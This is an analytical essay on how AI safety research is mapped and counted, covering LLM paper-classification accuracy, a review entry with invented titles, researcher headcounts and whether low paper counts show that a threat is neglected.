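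Newer studies have tested whether language models can sort papers into many categories. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automating Categorization* (Shahi and Hummel, 2025) tested how well models could assign 59,344 papers from all sciences to broad fields, using titles and abstracts. The best model reached 82% accuracy, about 8 percentage points better than BERT, an older language model that needs training on labelled examples. One reason to automate the job is speed. The paper cites a finding that librarians could classify about 11 publications an hour. At that rate, the conference study's 55,794 papers would take more than 5,000 hours.

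Shahi and Hummel's follow-up (2026), *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, tested a task closer to mapping safety research. Models chose one of four domains, such as life sciences, then a subject within it, such as medicine, then a topic, such as virology. The best model got 90.1% of domains and 80.5% of subjects right, but only about 50% of topics, so roughly six in ten papers given the right subject also got the right topic. Deciding whether a safety paper is about scheming or monitoring is more like choosing a topic than choosing a domain.

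The accuracy figures may be too high, because Shahi and Hummel counted some near misses as correct, such as answers with similar wording or meaning. They also removed papers without abstracts and subjects with fewer than 100 papers, and rare categories often matter to people studying neglected threats.

The models were open ones from 2024, and today's best models would almost certainly do better. But the categories also cause some of the difficulty. One topic combines hydrology, water chemistry, the study of lakes and other subjects. If two categories overlap and each paper can have only one label, even an excellent reader will often disagree with the official label.

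A model's settings also affect its accuracy. Google's Gemma 2 scored between 18% and 66% on the broad fields, depending on its temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The best temperature in the 2026 study was 0.8, high enough that a model may label the same paper differently from one run to the next. A mapping that names its model but not its settings is therefore hard to reproduce.

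### Invented titles

A reader from AE Studio found invented titles in the 2025 Shallow Review's entry on the company's "neglected approaches" agenda. The reader reported that all three outputs listed there had working links, but that their titles didn't match any real paper or post. The entry also cited a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which doesn't seem to exist. The critique's web address ended in "example-critique-neg-tax", which looks like a placeholder that a language model filled in.

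The reader listed the company's real outputs and suspected that the reviewers had missed text from a language model. The team said they wrote the text themselves, but they were replying to someone else's question about AI assistance. The reader and the team could both be right, because a model could have invented a title while extracting details from links, before anyone wrote the prose.

Arb Research promise to edit the review when readers report mistakes. It is unclear whether they have corrected this entry or how many others have the same fault.

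The invented titles didn't affect the number of outputs, because each one was attached to a real link, but they would mislead someone searching for the research by name. The invented critique is worse, because it could lead a newcomer to believe that someone had published an objection to the agenda when nobody had.

A short program could check for this kind of error by opening every link and comparing the page's title with the one in the review. Someone without a program could check a random sample. If all 50 links in a sample were correct, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all the links were wrong, or fewer than 48 of 800. Lowering that limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300 links, again all correct.

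Invented answers have been a problem in other classification work too. Shahi and Hummel cite a study in which ChatGPT sorted university courses with a precision of 0.73 but added hallucinated results in 48% of cases. Giving a model a fixed list of categories and rejecting any answer that isn't on it prevents most inventions, but the model can still choose the wrong category.

### Which checks are common, and which are rare?

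Many mapping makers publish their data. Arb Research provide a spreadsheet and the software they used to process their links. Riedel and Deibel's tags for rejected and borderline papers are more useful, because they let others look for papers that were wrongly excluded as well as wrongly included.

The conference study's team published the model's reasoning, which helps readers find papers that shouldn't have been counted. To find papers the model missed, readers would need to check the other 53,000 or so papers. The reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since a language model's written explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

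Expert comments have led to many corrections, but they work best for researchers who read the forums, because academics who have never heard of LessWrong won't report that their work is missing.

Few of the mappings had two people label the same papers independently and reported how often they agreed. One person coded each risk in the MIT repository, and one person assigned the newer labels in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study. Corm switched from a more expensive version of Claude to a cheaper one partway through, and did not report whether the two would tag the same paper the same way. In RAFT, three paid contractors voted on whether each organisation in a list was a university, a company or a research institute, a far easier question than whether a paper is about AI safety.

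ETO is an exception. Two sets of its human labels agreed on 75% of 256 articles. If every article has a correct answer, and both sets of labellers made independent mistakes at the same rate *e*, they would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.75

This gives an *e* of about 15%. A perfect classifier would appear to misclassify about one article in seven when measured against either set of labels.

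## Can paper counts show that a threat is neglected?

When a mapping lists very few papers on a threat, it is tempting to conclude that too few people are working on it. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Coverage: the corpus includes most of the research on the threat.
2. Labels: the papers on the threat carry its label.
3. Effort: the number of papers is a good guide to how much work people are doing.
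4. Priority: people should be doing more of this work than they are.

None of these four premises is absurd, but a paper count is good evidence of neglect only if all of them are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together only a 24% chance. If one of them is false, the threat could still be neglected.

### Does the corpus cover the threat?

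Multi-agent safety makes up about 2% of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, but about 8% of the outputs in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. Most of this gap comes from how the two sources define multi-agent safety. If the review's multi-agent branch included only the two agendas on how AI systems behave towards each other, it would have 24 of the 772 outputs, or 3%.

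Differences between the sources could easily explain the rest of the gap. The 24 outputs include a forum post by Jan Kulveit on whether it makes sense to treat an AI as an individual, which would never appear in conference proceedings. The conference figure also pools eight years, while the review covers one.

The narrower definition isn't clearly better for someone interested in catastrophes. It leaves out *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, because the paper is in a different part of the branch, under an agenda about whose values AI should follow. The broad count includes that paper but also one on whether AI can be politically neutral, so neither count measures research on a particular threat.

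The gap in coverage is much clearer for misuse, because Arb Research excluded most misuse research from their review. Other corpora have less obvious gaps. Of the 69,290 papers Silva analysed, 76.5% come from machine learning venues, 21.1% from natural language processing and 2.5% from ethics and society. Biologists who work on screening orders for dangerous DNA and many computer security researchers would probably publish elsewhere.

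A paper count can also miss relevant work because of its vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the proportion of its keyword matches that came from their safety list rather than their ethics list. They classed 2,874 papers as pure safety and 609 as mixed. Counting only the pure safety papers would leave out 17% of those that matched any safety keyword. The share left out would probably be largest for threats such as concentration of power, which people often discuss in the language of ethics.

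A simple way to test a mapping's coverage of a threat would be to ask specialists for the 20 papers on it they have found most useful, then look for those papers in the corpus. If only three are there, the mapping can't show whether the threat is neglected.

Even with good coverage, the second premise can be false, because a few labelling errors can badly distort the paper count for a category as small as scheming and deception.

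### Comparing papers with people

If paper counts tracked effort, subjects with similar numbers of researchers would have similar numbers of papers. Arb Research estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most of its agendas, which allows a rough check.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Outputs listed | Outputs per 100 FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | more than 500 | 18 | under 4 |
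| Safeguards | 100 or more | 6 | 6 or fewer |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 | 17–33 |
| Red-teaming | 100 or more | 57 | 57 or fewer |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 | 44–88 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 | 44–440 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 | 200 |

Sparse coding has more than twice as many outputs as iterative alignment, with at most a fifth of the people. The review has four other entries on related ways of adjusting a model's behaviour, and adding their outputs to iterative alignment would bring its total to 43. Iterative alignment would still have at least 12 people per output, compared with one or two in sparse coding.

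The highest rate in the table is more than 50 times the lowest. The learning-theoretic agenda, a small effort to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has the highest rate, but some of its outputs are forum posts.

These ratios are rough. The team call each list "some outputs", so a long list may partly reflect how thoroughly someone searched. "100 or more" has no upper limit, and the range for control is so wide that its rate could be close to sparse coding's or ten times as high. But only very large errors would make the rates equal.

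The figures for safeguards matter most for misuse, since one of the stated aims of safeguards work is to monitor for misuse. Most of the big AI companies fund this work. The six outputs alone give little indication that at least 100 people were doing it.

### A count of people

Stephen McAleese, who had worked on the 2024 Shallow Review, tried to measure effort directly in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed every technical safety organisation he could find, with its founding date, one category and an estimated number of FTEs. To estimate FTEs, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's research, then made what he called "an intuitive guess".

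He estimated that 67 active technical organisations had 604 FTEs, up from about 300 in his 2022 estimate. He also counted about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. These are the technical totals by category, summed from his table without the three organisations that had closed.

| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
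| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Seven smaller categories | 20 | 3% |

The amount of non-technical work is a strong reason to doubt that paper counts track effort. People in policy, advocacy and similar work make up almost half of McAleese's roughly 1,100 FTEs, but policy and governance account for only 1% of safety papers at the machine learning conferences, where most of these people were never trying to publish.

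The technical categories are harder to interpret because McAleese put each organisation in only one. He counted all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, although Arb Research list 13 safety teams at the company, including one for control and one for alignment evaluations. Without Anthropic, interpretability would have 82 FTEs, the same as the safety of language models. Multi-agent alignment would rise from 11 FTEs to 19 if it included ACS, which McAleese classed as interdisciplinary, and the Meaning Alignment Institute, which he put under value learning. Arb Research list both organisations in their multi-agent branch.

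Readers also questioned the estimates. One was surprised that they were so low for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese had estimated 30. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that he could be missing many employees who work on safety some of the time.

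The choice of whom to count as a safety researcher greatly affects the total. McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta add up to 90 FTEs, while Arb Research estimated more than 500 for iterative alignment alone. The two estimates are compatible only if most people whose job is to adjust models don't count as safety researchers. Counting people therefore requires an inclusion rule, just as counting papers does.

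A third objection was that safety organisations employ only some of the people who do safety research. McAleese's list includes several university groups, but it is easy to miss an academic who works on safety without calling it that. Researchers with no visible link to specialist organisations write most of the conference safety papers, so dividing the number of those papers by McAleese's FTE count would give a meaningless figure for papers per researcher.

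The figures for earlier years are less accurate. McAleese assumes that every organisation has been its present size since the year it was founded, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The organisations in his table founded by 2015 have 56 FTEs, and those founded in 2016 have another 52, which makes the field appear to nearly double in a year. A reader who remembered 2015 thought the field had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. Because the field started smaller than he assumed, his growth rate of 21% a year is probably too low.

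Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since his 2022 post. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing others now, and the true total could be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese thought this was a good observation but offered two other explanations for the rise. He had included more organisations this time, and his old model had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily.

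He did correct one clear error after a reader pointed out that the table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The table now has one row with 30.

### Why do some subjects produce more papers per person?

Many people at AI companies build working systems rather than write papers. If a post-training team finds a better way to stop a model from flattering users, the company can put it in the next release without publishing a paper. It may also want to keep the method from competitors. When companies do publish, they may put a lot of work into one document. Arb Research note that OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, run to about 60 pages and contain much of its public safety work. Such a document might represent months of testing by dozens of people, yet it would count as one output, if a mapping included it at all.

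Sparse coding suits academic publishing much better than testing whether a company could safely use an untrustworthy AI agent does. A student can take an open-weight model, change how the method breaks up the model's activity, and compare the result with earlier versions on a shared benchmark. Each improvement can be a separate paper, and the 44 outputs include papers on "BatchTopK", "Matryoshka" and "binary" variants. Testing an untrustworthy agent requires realistic tasks, ways for the agent to cheat, and monitors that might catch it, and a team could spend a year building these and write one paper.

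Outputs also vary in size. Riedel and Deibel observed that a typical blog post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. If a mapping includes posts, a subject whose researchers mostly write posts can look more productive for this reason alone.

The number of papers published on a threat each year is the number of people working on it multiplied by the average number of papers each person produces. If one threat has 50 papers and another has 10, the first has five times as many people working on it only if that average is the same for both. If researchers on the first threat publish five times as often, the two threats have the same number of people.

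Comparing a subject's paper counts across years avoids some of this problem, because *y* usually changes less from year to year than it differs between subjects. The exception is when an organisation stops publishing, as MIRI did.

### How much work should a threat get?

Even a perfect measure of effort wouldn't show whether there was too little of it. That also depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much more research would help. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *s* is its severity, and *g* is the fraction of the risk that some extra work would remove, the benefit of that work is:

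*p* × *s* × *g*

A paper count has no direct bearing on *p* or *s*, but it can be a clue to *g*, because the first researchers on a problem often find the easiest improvements.

Suppose two threats would be equally bad. Threat A has 100 researchers and a 5% chance of happening, and threat B has 10 researchers and a 0.5% chance. Ten more people would remove 1% of the risk from A, or 5% of the risk from B because so much there remains untried. They would lower the chance of A by 0.05 percentage points or the chance of B by 0.025, so they should work on A, although it already has ten times as many researchers. If B's probability were 2% and the number of researchers on each threat stayed the same, they would lower it by 0.1 points and should work on B.

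Counts are more informative in the special case where every doubling of the people working on a threat removes the same fraction of its risk. One more person is then worth ten times as much in a group of ten as in a group of 100. If two threats are also equally likely, equally severe and equally easy to reduce, the one with fewer people should get the next researcher. But people who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about how likely, severe and easy to reduce the threats are. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a hundred times more likely than a disaster caused by many AIs interacting could think the 2% for multi-agent safety is too high.

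The value of further work doesn't always fall as a subject grows. Three researchers with no shared benchmarks and nobody to review their papers might each achieve more if ten others joined them. Some research has to wait for better models, and some threats may need laws or vaccines more than technical papers. A subject may also have few papers because people tried it and found that it didn't work.

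Extra research could even do harm. A commenter on the 2025 Shallow Review argued that work on control raises the chance of doom by making "canaries" less likely, presumably meaning small incidents that would warn people before a disaster. Most people working on control would disagree, but someone who accepted the argument would prefer no conference papers on control to nine.

Comparisons with other fields don't settle whether AI safety is neglected. One reader of McAleese's analysis suggested comparing his totals with the number of people working on climate change, to show how small they are. McAleese answered that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one, Isaac Newton. Judging by projects such as the sequencing of the human genome, he thought a few thousand talented people might be enough for AI safety. The reader replied that having too few would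 be much worse than having too many. This is a better argument for expansion than the climate comparison, because it depends on the stakes rather than on what is normal in another field.

Citations can't supply the missing judgement of importance. Riedel and Deibel warned that the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations are "massive". They wrote that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and that the most discussed topics on Twitter aren't the most important ones either. They added that papers on the edge of their subject, such as those closer to self-driving cars, can dominate the rankings because they have a wider audience. Weighting each threat's papers by citations would therefore favour threats that overlap with popular research.

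### When is a low count still useful?

Someone could accept all this and reply that counts are only meant to flag subjects for closer study. On this view, a low count is a reason to spend a few days finding out why it is low, not to move money or change careers, and a mapping is an easy way to choose which subjects to investigate.

This is a good reply when the corpus covers the places where researchers working on the threat publish and the gap is too large for ordinary errors to explain. Suppose a mapping misses half of a threat's papers and mislabels half of the rest, and the researchers working on that threat publish a fifth as often as others. Together, these would make the effort look 20 times smaller than it is. Under those conditions, a threat with a third as many papers as another would hardly deserve to be flagged as neglected.

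The flag is also more reliable if different kinds of count agree. Interpretability has about 15 times as many conference papers as multi-agent safety, about eight times as many outputs in the Shallow Review (using the narrower definition), and about 11 times as many people in McAleese's table. These sources have different biases, so multi-agent safety is probably a much smaller field than interpretability. It is therefore reasonable to investigate further, for example by asking multi-agent safety researchers what they would do with more people and how much of the interpretability work already helps them.

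Conference paper counts make control look far more neglected than other measures do. Interpretability has 73 times as many conference papers as control, but only nine times as many outputs in the Shallow Review and 11 times as many people. Most of the gap in conference papers therefore seems to come from where people publish or how the papers were labelled.

The reply fails for misuse in the Shallow Review, where the count for it is low because of a decision about scope. It also fails if people stop examining threats that have high counts. Hundreds of papers on a threat could all test the same weak defence, and this would not be visible in the count.

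Paper counts also can't flag a threat that has no category. None of the conference study's 17 subdomains is for gradual disempowerment, so the study has no low count to suggest that this threat is neglected. Someone looking for neglected threats would do better to list the threats first, then search for research on each one, including threats that have no category in any mapping.
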